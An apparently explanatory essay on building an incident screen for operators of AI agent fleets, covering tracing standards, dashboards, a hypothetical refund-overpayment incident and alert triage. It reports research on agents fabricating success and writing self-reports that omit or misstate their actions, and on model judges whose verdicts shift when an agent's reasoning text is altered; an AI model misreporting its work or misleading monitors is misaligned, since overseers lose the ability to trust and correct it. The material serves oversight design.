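# Designing the operator's view of AI agent incidents

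## What an operator needs to know when an agent goes wrong

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, calling tools along the way. A tool is anything the program can run at the model's request, such as a database search, a shell command or a payment. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and move data, often with many running at once. The operator is the person who has to respond when an agent goes wrong. Operators may not have built the agents and may have only minutes to act. The operator view is the screen they work from. It has to show what happened, what is happening now, what caused it and how certain that cause is, why it matters, and which responses are available.

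### How an agent works, and what counts as an incident

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and, in outline, every other agent. The program first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read, from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then either gives the user a final answer or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, possibly through hundreds of tool calls, until the model gives a final answer.

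That closing message marks little more than the end of the loop. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is usually the code it changed along the way. For an agent with access to a payment system, it would be the money it sent. Errors also carry forward, because whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text the model reads at later steps. One wrong lookup early in a task can therefore affect everything after it without any component crashing.

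*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines incidents as events involving the use of agents that directly or indirectly cause harm. It uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's term "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. This distinction suits an investigator, who arrives afterwards and can find out whether harm occurred, but an operator arrives when only some of the harm has happened. For the operator's purposes, an incident is an event or run of events in which agents cause harm, or will probably do so unless someone acts. This definition uses "probably", which is stricter than "plausibly", because almost any agent that can make payments could plausibly do harm, and an operator who treated each one as an incident would have no attention left for the real ones.

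This definition does not require a faulty model. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-support agent that looks up each customer's order history before offering advice. When limits on the number of lookups keep that history from reaching the model, the agent sometimes offers generic advice instead.

### Operator, developer and user

People oversee agents from several positions, and each gives them different information. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists approving a plan, monitoring a stream of activity, intervening during a run, inspecting the finished result and investigating an incident. It notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a low-level tool call.

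A user checking an answer has the narrowest view. A customer who asks for a refund, for example, sees one conversation and can judge whether the reply looks right. She cannot see that a dozen other agents are making the same mistake, and she may have no reason to mention a mistake in her favour.

A developer debugging an agent sees far more than an operator does, and wants to learn why the program behaved as it did and change it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of developers who use software agents, found that much of their oversight happens before the agent starts work. They configure the agent to guard against mistakes they expect, revise its plan with it and supply parts of the solution in advance. An operator who gets an alert about agents that someone else configured has done none of this. The operator's job is to limit the damage across every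 affected agent, if necessary before anyone can explain the failure.

The same person can be both an operator and a developer of a service. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a trial in which all eight on-call operators came from the team that developed the service, which was the company's usual policy. The researchers warn anyone repeating the study that these operators may have known things about the service from building it. The same caution applies to testing an operator view, because developers may do well with a screen that leaves out facts they already know.

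*To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) reports that 40.6% of the 101 survey respondents who answered about infrastructure and operations work wanted help with the first phase of an incident: working out which services it affects, which recent changes might have contributed, and how it compares with earlier incidents. Respondents did not want AI to carry out recovery actions on live systems without human oversight. They were describing incidents in software services generally, so the figure is only indirect evidence about agents. But operators need the same information in an agent incident, with the added difficulty that the agent produces its own fluent account of what happened.

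### The records an agent leaves

Metrics are numbers that a system samples over time, such as the share of requests that fail or the time a reply takes. Logs are timestamped entries that software writes as events occur. A trace links all the steps taken to serve one request or task, so a reader can follow it across components. Monitoring products for agents collect all three. According to *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026), they do so for inspection after the fact, without influencing the run.

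Two further records matter for agents, and they differ in who writes them. The surrounding software writes the action log, which records the agent's tool calls as they happen. The agent writes the self-report, an account of what it did that is usually its final message.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how far agents' self-reports diverge from their logged actions in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the types of action in the log. Neither figure depended on whether a human later had to correct the work, so a sparse report is not a sign that something went wrong. The further an agent had strayed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble that plan.

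A summary that mentions one action in eleven is a bad place for an operator to look for the one that did harm. Omissions aren't lies, though, and nobody wants a summary that lists every file an agent opened. The study also covers only coding agents. After a long run, the model may write its closing message from a condensed history of its work, because Codex, as Bolin explains, condenses earlier history to stay within the amount of text a model can read at once.

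Some self-reports are false. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found fabricated success (a claim of results or completion backed by fake evidence) in 26% of failed runs. A true self-report can be just as unhelpful, because an agent that faithfully follows the wrong rule it was given is accurate when it reports "task completed."

### An invented incident

In a hypothetical incident, a retailer runs 40 customer-service agents that can look up the company's refund policy and issue refunds.

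- **08:45** Someone changes the agents' prompt.
- **09:00** The lookup tool begins returning an outdated refund policy to some of the 40 agents.
- **09:20** By now 12 agents have issued 180 refunds. Of these, 150 exceed the current limit, by £120 on average, which makes £18,000 in excess payments.
- **10:00** The payments leave in a bank batch. Until then the company can cancel them.

Every agent reports that it completed its tasks. Error rates and response times are normal because the lookups return an answer and the payments go through, so a standard dashboard shows no sign of a problem. The outdated policy is the obvious explanation, but the prompt change fifteen minutes earlier could also be the cause, and at 09:20 nobody has ruled it out.

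In a similar case, a customer-service agent reportedly approved refunds on its own in disregard of the refund policy. DigitalToday, relaying a CNBC report, attributes the account to Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president. Viswesan blamed unexpected situations interacting with automated decisions, not a technical defect. The account is second-hand and includes no figures. In the same article, Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft says autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale.

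People often discover agent problems late, at least in the cases researchers have counted. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examined 30 publicly reported incidents with coding agents. No report described the person noticing a problem before the agent acted. The person noticed during the action in 9 incidents, afterwards but before further effects in 5, and only after damage had occurred in 16. People are more likely to write up the bad cases, so the true share of late discoveries is probably lower. The operator in the refund incident is fairly lucky by this standard, because the payments have been issued but the money has not yet left.

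### Perception, comprehension, projection

The standard account of what an operator needs to know comes from research on pilots and other people who run complex systems. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, defined situation awareness in 1988 as having three levels. Perception is taking in the relevant elements of a situation, comprehension is understanding what they mean, and projection is anticipating their state in the near future. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses this definition. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley built these levels into a model of decision making and treated attention and working memory as the critical limits on what an operator can take in. An operator may therefore miss an important fact if the screen shows it among a hundred others.

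Each level can fail in its own way. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, which applies the model to hospital incidents, reproduces Endsley's classification of these errors. For each level, the table below lists the questions an operator view must answer and an error an operator could easily make in the refund incident.

| Level | Questions for the view | The answer at 09:20 | A likely error |
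|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What happened? What is happening now? | 12 agents have issued 180 refunds, 150 of them over the limit; more may be going out | The data are not available: the dashboard has no measure of refunds against the limit |
| Comprehension | Why did it happen, and how sure is anyone? Why does it matter? | Outdated policy or prompt change, neither confirmed; £18,000 in excess, still cancellable | A wrong mental model: the operator reads "completed" as "correct" |
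| Projection | Where is it heading? | More excess payments, and no cancellation after 10:00 | Over-projection: the operator assumes the present rate will hold |

The view has no separate panel for projection, which falls partly under what is happening now (is the incident still growing?) and partly under why it matters (what could it still damage?). The agents have issued 150 over-limit refunds in 20 minutes, or 7.5 a minute. A rough forecast at that rate is another 300 by 10:00, which would bring the excess to £54,000. But the rate would rise if the tool began serving the old policy to more agents and fall if customers stopped asking for refunds, so a view that displays the £54,000 should also display the assumption that the rate stays constant.

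The National Academies cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. Critics object that the analysis included only positive, statistically significant correlations, which guaranteed the result. Others find the concept circular because people blame an operator's bad response on lost awareness, then cite that response as proof that she lost it. These objections are reasons not to treat awareness as a measured cause of good decisions, but they matter much less when the levels of awareness serve as a checklist of what a screen has to provide.

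The checklist matters more when the operator has been watching a system that mostly runs itself. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews research indicating that more automation improves routine performance and often lightens the workload, but reduces situation awareness and makes recovery worse when the automation fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same finding to people who supervise coding agents and lose touch with the code they are supposed to review. A designer should therefore assume that the operator begins handling an incident with little awareness of what the agent has been doing.

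### From awareness to a decision

An operator could get all three levels right and still not know what to do. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorses the concept and also discusses the distinction between awareness and decision or action. Suppose two operators have the same accurate picture of the refund incident. One suspends refunds on all 40 agents, and the other suspends them only on the 12 known to have overpaid. They disagree about how many customers to keep waiting to protect the company's money, and no further fact about the incident would settle that.

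The operator's choice of response also depends on factors outside the incident. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* lists the authority to intervene and enough time to act before the consequences unfold, alongside situation awareness. Where AI runs too fast for people to follow each step, the National Academies do not expect anyone to catch errors before they occur, but a person may still be able to switch the automation off or change its behaviour from outside. An operator with 40 agents issuing refunds is in this position, so the view needs a section showing the available responses.

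At 09:20 the operator has to decide whether to stop refunds before anyone has confirmed the cause, how many agents the stop should cover, and what to do about the payments already waiting for the bank.

The first part depends on whether over-limit refunds are still going out, and on the cause. Correcting the policy in the lookup tool ends the incident only if the tool is the cause. If the cause is the 08:45 prompt change, the agents could keep overpaying even with the right policy in their prompts. Suspending refunds works in either case, but it delays customers with valid claims. How many agents to suspend depends on which of them have received the outdated policy. That number may be larger than 12, because an agent that has the wrong policy but hasn't yet received a refund request looks exactly like a healthy one.

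The operator needs to know which of the 180 waiting refunds are within the limit. Thirty are, and cancelling everything would withhold money from customers who are owed it. The operator also needs to know how long cancellation takes. If cancelling 150 payments takes 15 minutes, the operator has to start by 09:45, and each minute that the overpayments continue before then adds seven or eight payments to cancel.

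## What conventional monitoring tools show, and what they leave out

The operator in the refund incident would probably turn first to the monitoring tools the company already has. These tools work well for the websites, databases and payment services that engineers designed them to monitor, but the agents could overpay customers all morning without any change in the charts.

### How conventional monitoring works

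O'Reilly's *Monitoring distributed systems*, a chapter on how Google's reliability engineers watch their services, defines monitoring as collecting, processing and displaying real-time numbers about a system, such as counts of requests and errors. A dashboard puts a service's most important numbers on one prebuilt page. An alert notifies a person, usually because a metric has crossed a preset threshold, such as more than 1% of payments failing over five minutes.

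An engineer can learn from that alert that payments are failing, but she needs other records to find out where. She can search the logs for an error message or a customer's number. She can also open a trace, which consists of spans. Each span covers one operation and records its name, its start and end times, and the larger operation it belongs to. In a trace of a slow checkout, a three-second span for the whole checkout might contain a brief span for the stock check and a 2.8-second span for the card payment, so the engineer knows to look at the card payment. A monitoring tool can also combine many traces into a service map, a diagram of which services call which others.

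Google's engineers want most dashboards to include some form of four measures, known as the golden signals. Packt's *Applying monitoring principles in SRE* gives short definitions:

- **Latency:** the time a system needs to return a response.
- **Traffic:** the amount of demand on the system.
- **Errors:** the number of requests that fail completely or partially.
- **Saturation:** how much of its maximum load the system is using.

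Newer tools start from much the same list. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives monitoring tools a common format for metrics, logs and traces, announced a tool that monitors Linux programs without changes to their code. The project suggested that users start with request rates, errors, latency and service dependencies (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

### What a healthy dashboard assumes

The golden signals work because ordinary software tends to fail in ways that are easy to count. A crashed database refuses connections and an overloaded one responds slowly. In both cases a metric changes, so operators can detect the failure without defining a correct answer beforehand. The main assumption is that failures show up as errors, delay or load.

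This assumption had exceptions long before AI agents. The O'Reilly chapter gives a hypothetical example in which anyone can read private content because a software update dropped the access rules and allowed every request. Those requests succeed quickly, so all four signals could look healthy. To catch the problem, a team would need a specific test, such as a program that regularly requests a private page without permission and raises an alert if the page loads.

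Some definitions of an error include such cases. FireHydrant's *4 SRE Golden Signals (What they are and why they matter)* counts a request as failed if it returns a success code with inaccurate content. By that definition, the lookup tool in the refund incident made an error every time it returned the outdated policy. These errors are hard to count. A web server attaches a status code to every response automatically, but software can only detect an outdated policy if it has the current one to compare it with.

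Conventional alerts also depend on someone having predicted the failure. Honeycomb's *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, where a team chooses its questions before a failure, from observability, where the team records enough context to ask new questions afterwards. Honeycomb sells observability tools, so it has an interest in the contrast, but its examples are apt and include a tool call that pulls the wrong document and a wrong answer. Even with that context recorded, an operator looking at a normal dashboard at 09:20 has no reason to ask new questions.

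Conventional monitoring tools rely on the reader to work out the cause of a failure. Google's engineers think monitoring should address both what is broken and why, but they avoid systems that try to detect causality automatically. They also report limited success with rules that explain a fault in one service by a fault in another. Their caution makes sense for teams that know their own services, but it is less helpful to an operator who has never seen the agents' prompt.

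### What OpenTelemetry records about an agent

OpenTelemetry has extended its format to generative AI through semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for the fields that software records. If an agent follows them, any compatible monitoring tool can read its data. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows this with GitHub Copilot in the VS Code editor. Each trace has a span for the whole agent run, which contains a span for each model call and each tool call.

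OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating and running agents, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, tool calls and document retrieval. Both specifications distinguish fields that software should normally record from fields it should record only if the company opts in. The table below lists the main fields.

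| Operation | Normally recorded, where available | Recorded only if the company opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Agent run | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model; tokens used; why the model stopped | Standing instructions; messages to and from the model; definitions of the available tools |
| Model call | Model; tokens used; why the model stopped | Standing instructions; messages to and from the model |
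| Tool call | Tool's name, type and description; identifier of the call | Arguments passed to the tool; result it returned |
| Document retrieval | Identifier of the data source | Search text; documents returned |

(A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write text.) Every span also has a start and end time, and an error type if the operation failed.

The right-hand column matters most for the refund incident. The agent passes the refund amount to the payment tool as an argument, and the lookup tool returns the policy text as a result. By default, the trace contains neither, so a correct refund and one that is £120 too high would produce the same spans, apart from their identifiers and timings.

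OpenTelemetry has sound reasons for this default. Prompts and outputs often contain personal data, they take up a lot of space, and regulation may restrict who can see them. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the trace, so the company can control access to the content separately. An operator with forty minutes left before a bank deadline may therefore find that she needs a second system, and a permission she doesn't have, to read the policy an agent received. The retailer could avoid this by recording a few specific values in the trace, such as the refund amount and the policy's version number, and leaving the conversations out.

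If the retailer assigned a new version number each time it changed the prompt, an engineer could use the agent's version field to separate the runs from before and after 08:45. But software records the version only when the application provides one, and a team that edits a prompt in place may not think of the edit as a new version.

OpenTelemetry's conventions also include fields for quality evaluations, among them the evaluation's name, a label for its score and the evaluator's written explanation. These fields standardise how a company stores a judgment that an answer was poor, but the company has to find its own evaluator, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model.

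The conventions have no fields for some facts about oversight. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that they provide no way to record a person's approval or link it to the action it authorised. To fill a similar gap for permission checks, *0033 Observability*, a proposal from the Kubernetes project Kube Agentic Networking, suggests new fields for whether a policy check allowed or denied an action. Without such fields, an operator reading a trace could not tell whether the retailer's payment system had checked a refund against the limit and allowed it, or had never checked it.

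### A format that is still changing

OpenTelemetry still classifies its generative AI conventions as in development. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 so they could develop at their own pace, and had made no official release from it by August 21. In May, Greptime (2026) found no public timeline for a stable version.

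Changes to OpenTelemetry's conventions have been large enough to affect anyone building a screen. Greptime records that version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model's provider and reorganised the chat history. Version 1.40 added a span for document retrieval, and 1.41 changed the spans for agent runs and tool calls. If a chart still queries the old name after the software has switched to the new one, it will be empty, and an operator could take an empty error chart to mean there were no errors.

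To avoid breaking existing charts, OpenTelemetry asks software that already follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep doing so by default and to offer the latest version as an option. As a result, a company whose agents run on several frameworks may collect the same fact under different names, and would have to reconcile those names before counting it across all its agents.

Each framework takes separate work to connect. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this work as finding places in the framework's code to record from, matching its operations to the conventions, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

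### What current agent products add

The Aspire Dashboard is a free, open-source viewer for this data. In OpenTelemetry's walkthrough, selecting a trace shows its tree of spans, with the model, token counts and stopping reason for each model call. Another page charts how long model calls take and how many tokens they use. If the company records content, the viewer also shows a run as a chat, with the standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's replies, and each tool call's arguments and results. Many other monitoring platforms show the same content as raw structured text, which is hard to read. OpenTelemetry recommends the dashboard for local development and debugging, and does not present it as a tool for handling incidents.

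Grafana Labs, which makes widely used dashboard software, also treats the agent's conversation as the thing to observe in its Agent Observability product, according to DeveloperZine's *AIエージェントは「会話」で観測する*, a report on a company press event in November 2026. Anthony Woods, a co-founder, also described a system in which several AI agents look for an incident's root cause. This departs from Google's older advice to leave causes to people. In a survey Grafana released the same day, Japanese IT leaders considered the basis for an AI's judgment, its degree of confidence and rules for approval important when deciding whether to delegate work to it. To satisfy them, a tool that proposes causes would have to show the basis for each one and its degree of confidence.

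Honeycomb offers Agent Timeline as part of its agent observability range. *Good Agents Need Good Managers* (Honeycomb, 2026) describes the range as tracing an agent's decisions, tool use and handoffs, and lists a separate product for tracking behaviour, performance and cost across a fleet of agents. The fleet product is closer to what the refund operator needs, since 12 of her 40 agents share one problem. But performance and cost measure how the agents run, and an agent that wrongly sends a customer £120 costs no more to run than one that refuses.

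Datadog, another monitoring company, converts OpenTelemetry's fields into its own format for latency, token use, cost, model and stopping reason. Users can then view an agent's traces beside the traces, logs and metrics of the rest of their software. If the lookup tool is an ordinary web service with its own logs, an engineer could follow a bad refund from the agent's run into that service's logs without leaving Datadog.

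### The refund incident on these screens

Suppose the retailer has all of this in place, with the default settings. The table shows what its panels would display at 09:20.

| Panel | Reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Normal | Every lookup returns a policy and every payment request succeeds |
| Latency | Normal | An outdated policy takes no longer to fetch than a current one |
| Traffic | Probably normal | Customers are contacting the company at their usual rate |
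| Saturation | Normal | The agents and the payment service have their usual workload |
| Service map | Normal | The agents call the services they always call, and all of them respond |
| Tokens and cost | Normal | The two versions of the policy are about the same length |
| Agent runs | Completed | Each run ends with a final answer and no error |

Traffic is the least certain row. If the current policy is to pay larger claims up to the limit, using the outdated one changes only the size of each payment. If the current policy is to refuse those claims or pass them to a person, the agents are now issuing refunds they would otherwise have withheld, and a chart of payment requests would show a rise that looks like ordinary busy traffic on most dashboards.

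An operator who suspected a problem could open one of the over-limit refunds in a trace viewer. A simple case would have six spans: the whole run, a model call, the policy lookup, another model call, the refund, and a final model call for the closing message. None of them would show an error. With content recording on, she could read the policy text and the refund amount, and she would see the mistake if she already knew the current limit.

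She would then know about one refund. To learn that 12 agents had issued 150 of them, she would have to search every refund call since 09:00 and compare the amounts with the limit. Recorded arguments make that possible but not necessarily easy. According to OpenTelemetry, some programming languages cannot yet attach structured values to spans, so the tool may have to extract each amount from a longer piece of text before it can add them up. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A one-in-ten sample would miss most of the payments she needs to cancel, so she has to get the list from the payment system.

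A conventional dashboard could have caught the incident with one extra metric, the number of refunds above the current limit. This is the best argument that existing tools are adequate, and any retailer with refund agents should probably have such a metric. But the metric has to get the limit from somewhere other than the lookup tool. Otherwise it would compare each refund with the same outdated policy the agent had followed, and would report no violations. The O'Reilly chapter makes a similar point about slow databases: engineers need to measure the database's speed from both the web server and the database itself, or they can't tell a slow database from a slow network.

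The dashboard could also mislead the operator about the cause. Google's engineers sometimes include recent software or configuration changes on their dashboards, and when something goes wrong they look for what else happened around the same time. In the refund incident, an operator doing this would find the prompt change at 08:45. The lookup tool may have begun returning an old policy at 09:00 without anyone deploying anything, in which case the dashboard would not list a change. An operator who saw only the prompt change might reverse it and close the incident while the agents kept overpaying.

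### Three screens compared

The table below compares these tools with the operator view. The last column describes a design the retailer could build, based on the facts of the refund incident.

| | Conventional dashboard | Agent trace viewer | Operator view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit shown | A service, such as payments | One agent run or conversation | One incident, across every affected agent and payment |
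| Intended reader | An engineer who knows the service | A developer debugging an agent | The person responding, who may not have built the agents |
| Question answered | Is the service working, and how fast? | What did this agent do at each step? | What is going wrong, how far has it spread, and what can be done? |
| Treatment of cause | Recent changes appear beside the symptoms, and the engineer draws the conclusion | The inputs and outputs of each step are available if recorded, and the developer draws the conclusion | Outdated policy and prompt change both appear as suspected, with the evidence for each |
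| Treatment of harm | None, unless the company adds a metric for it | None, though a reader may infer it from the tool's arguments | £18,000 in excess payments, cancellable until 10:00 |
| Response offered | Usually a separate procedure or tool | Changes to the agent, made elsewhere | Suspend refunds on some or all agents; cancel the over-limit payments |

These are typical forms, but companies customise their dashboards, and a vendor could add a stop button to a trace viewer. The unit shown is the hardest feature to change because the rest of the screen depends on it. A viewer organised by conversation has no obvious place for a total across 150 conversations, or for a deadline that applies to all of them.

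### Whether to extend existing tools or build a separate view

One argument for extending existing tools is that companies can reuse the way they already handle data. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, points out that agent traces in the standard format can pass through a company's existing collection system, which already has rules for sampling and for removing sensitive data. Groves is an engineer at Datadog, which benefits when customers keep everything in one product, but reusing the system does avoid duplicate work. A separate system would need its own version of those rules, and a mistake in them could expose customers' conversations.

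Rubin Lake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* argues that agent incidents rarely stay within the language model, so teams need to connect prompts and tool calls with downstream services and infrastructure. In the refund incident, for example, if the lookup tool is at fault, the proof is probably in the logs of a non-AI service, which a screen limited to agents would not show.

A second monitoring system would also place demands on staff. On-call engineers already know their existing dashboards, and an incident is a bad time to learn a new one. Someone would also have to maintain the second system. The O'Reilly chapter reports that a Google reliability team of 10 to 12 people typically has one or two members whose main job is its monitoring systems, even with a great deal of shared infrastructure to build on. A retailer is unlikely to have a person to spare for this. The two systems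 can also show different figures, and an operator who finds 180 refunds on one screen and 165 on another will lose time working out which is right.

The case for a separate view is that operators need different information from developers. TinyFish argues that the conventions help developers debug, which is useful but different from establishing who approved what. Most of the spans from 180 refunds also won't help the operator decide whether to suspend the agents. Adding panels to the existing dashboard would give her the missing facts, but she would have to find them among dozens of charts showing normal readings.

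Monitoring systems measure how the software is running, but a separate view can also include facts they do not usually hold. For example, whether a payment can still be cancelled depends on the bank's timetable, and whether it was too large depends on the company's policy.

Supporters of extension are right that a company should use the data it already has, but operators also need the separate view that others propose. A company can provide both by building a new page on top of its existing records. For the retailer, that page could open from the current dashboard and link each figure to the traces and logs behind it, so that an engineer who doubts a number can check it with tools she knows. The retailer would still have to add the amount of each refund, the limit in force from a source independent of the lookup tool, the version of the prompt behind each run, and whether the bank has taken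 the payment.

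## Which incidents reach the operator, and in what order

A page about the refund incident is useless until software detects the refunds and brings them to someone's attention. First, a monitor has to raise an alert based on a signal such as a refund amount or a quality score. A person or program then has to check whether the alert is real, combine it with other alerts about the same problem, and rank the resulting incident in the operator's queue.

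### From signal to alert

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule. If the retailer compares every refund with the current limit, taken from a source other than the lookup tool, it gets an alert for each of the 150 excessive payments and none for the other 30. Fixed rules can't detect many agent failures, because no formula can determine whether an answer was relevant or a tool choice was sensible. For these, companies use a model-based judge, which is a second language model that reads the record of a run and grades it against written criteria.

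Judges are less consistent than rules. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* cites research in which judges' verdicts changed when testers reworded the criteria without changing the meaning. It also cites research in which altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, could raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. According to the review, judges are better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

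PagerDuty (2026), which sells incident-response software, describes how it handles judges' alerts about its own agents. Its engineers take such an alert to mean "something might be broken", whereas a conventional alert means that something is broken. They also ask whether the alert should wake anyone. If an assistant's answers become less relevant, the remedy is usually a new prompt or a different model, which an engineer is unlikely to get right in fifteen minutes at 2 a.m. But the drop in relevance could also come from a failed upstream service, which is an ordinary software fault.

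To tell these apart, PagerDuty has another AI agent investigate first. It checks whether the monitor has already recovered, pulls the failing traces, summarises the patterns in the judge's explanations and, where useful, looks for recent code changes. It then gives the responder a diagnosis and a ranked list of next steps. In PagerDuty's example, a chat assistant's score for choosing the right tools had fallen below its threshold. The triage agent found a real but minor decline and recommended closing the incident, with follow-up work on the assistant's prompt.

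In that example the responder was already on the incident page, so the triage saved her some work but did not prevent the alert. PagerDuty wants to use triage to decide which incidents need a person at all. It also plans to re-check noisy scores automatically and to sort incidents by type of failure. It gives no figures for how often the diagnoses are right.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs in a day and 10 of them go badly wrong. A judge catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It raises 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990), so only about 8% of the alerts that reach the operator are real.

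The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of runs that are bad), *c* is the share of bad runs the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of good runs it wrongly flags. The result is low in this example because *b* is only 0.1%. If the company tested the same judge on a set of runs in which half were bad, 99% of its alerts would be real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that benchmarks contain a far higher share of bad cases than any real deployment, so a score that depends on precision (the share of alerts that are real) is a poor predictor of how a monitor will perform in deployment.

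Security teams have long had the problem. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalising it for security alerts, and reports that only about 0.01% of daily alerts in one large operation were linked to real attacks.

A company can reduce false alerts by raising the judge's threshold, but the judge will then miss more bad runs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) recommends setting a limit on false alerts, then choosing the threshold that catches the most bad runs within it. The limit should depend on how many alerts people have time to review. For example, if the retailer's staff can look into 20 false alerts a day, the judge may flag at most 0.2% of good runs.

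Some judges cannot meet such a budget. A judge that grades runs from 1 to 5 has only a few possible thresholds. If it gives the worst grade to 1% of good runs, every threshold that flags anything will flag at least 1% of good runs.

The company also has to say whether its false alert rate is per step or per run. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of steps, and its errors are independent, it has about a 39% chance of raising at least one false alert in a 50-step run, compared with 1% for a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of runs.

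### What a second check and grouping change

Now suppose the company adds a second check that keeps 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones. About 8 true alerts and 10 false ones remain, so about 45% of the remaining alerts are real, but the company now misses about two of the day's ten bad runs instead of one.

The gain depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If an ambiguous log led the judge to flag a good run, another model reading the same log may well flag it too. A second check that dismissed only half of the false alerts would raise the share of alerts that are real to 14%.

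Some evidence suggests that a separate check can work. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested a triage system called AIDA on 1,247 security alerts. One part of AIDA investigates an alert and commits to a verdict, and another part makes the final decision. The second part reversed 31 verdicts, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the first had escalated. But the full system still missed seven attacks.

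Grouping can also change the share of entries that are real. Suppose all nine true alerts come from one fault, so that grouping turns them into a single entry. If the 100 false alerts have nothing in common, they stay separate, and only 1 entry in 101 is real. If the false alerts come from five kinds of ordinary request that the judge repeatedly flags by mistake, grouping leaves six entries, one of them real.

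| Treatment | Entries in the queue | Real entries | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 109 | 9 | 8% |
| Second check | 18 | 8 | 45% |
| Grouping, unrelated false alerts | 101 | 1 | 1% |
| Grouping, five kinds of false alert | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Second check, then grouping, unrelated false alerts | 11 | 1 | 9% |

The last row is hardly more precise than the first, but it produces a much better queue. The operator has 11 entries to review instead of 109, and the real incident stands out because it contains eight alerts and the others contain one each.

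Grouping alerts by cause is difficult early on, because nobody has confirmed the cause. If the retailer's software grouped alerts under "outdated policy", it might leave out overpayments by agents that had received the current policy, and those are the cases that would point to the 08:45 prompt change. It is safer to group alerts by what they visibly share, here refunds above the limit since 09:00, and let the operator split the group if it turns out to contain two problems.

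Once an incident is under way, the main difficulty shifts from false alerts to too many true ones. Five in six refunds since 09:00 exceed the limit, so even an imperfect monitor's alerts would nearly all be correct. The fixed rule would raise 150 true alerts in 20 minutes, far too many for an operator to read.

### How many alarms one operator can handle

Refineries and chemical plants have had the same problem for decades. Staff at the Milford Haven refinery faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 accident there, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from HSE, the British safety regulator. The main references today are ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021)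 compiles figures from both.

| Measure | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console | About 1 every ten minutes; more than 2 is poor |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 under ISA-18.2; up to 20, the EEMUA figure, is sub-optimal |
| Alarm flood | Begins above 10 alarms in ten minutes, ends below 5 |
| Time spent in flood | Less than 1% |
| Split of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

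These limits reflect how long people take to deal with an alarm. ISA-18.2 bases the average rate on the time an operator needs to detect an alarm, diagnose the situation, respond, and verify that the response worked (quoted in *Evaluating alarm system performance in a multi operator control room*, by the consultancy exida).

Alarm rates were far above the limits before a fire killed two workers at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, counted 3,712 alarms at one console in the twelve hours before the fire. At 6:10 p.m. on the evening of the fire, an alarm warned of a high liquid level in a fuel gas drum. The console colour-coded it as high priority, but 55 alarms arrived over the next seven minutes, and an operator did not radio the workers outside until 6:17. The CSB concluded that the alarm flood had contributed to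 the incident by overwhelming and distracting the operators, and noted that ranking alarms by priority can fail in an extreme flood.

Averages can hide a day like that. A console could be in flood for seven hours straight in a 30-day month and still meet the 1% target. The CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual floods, including their duration and peak rate, and the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) records that ISA intends to do so.

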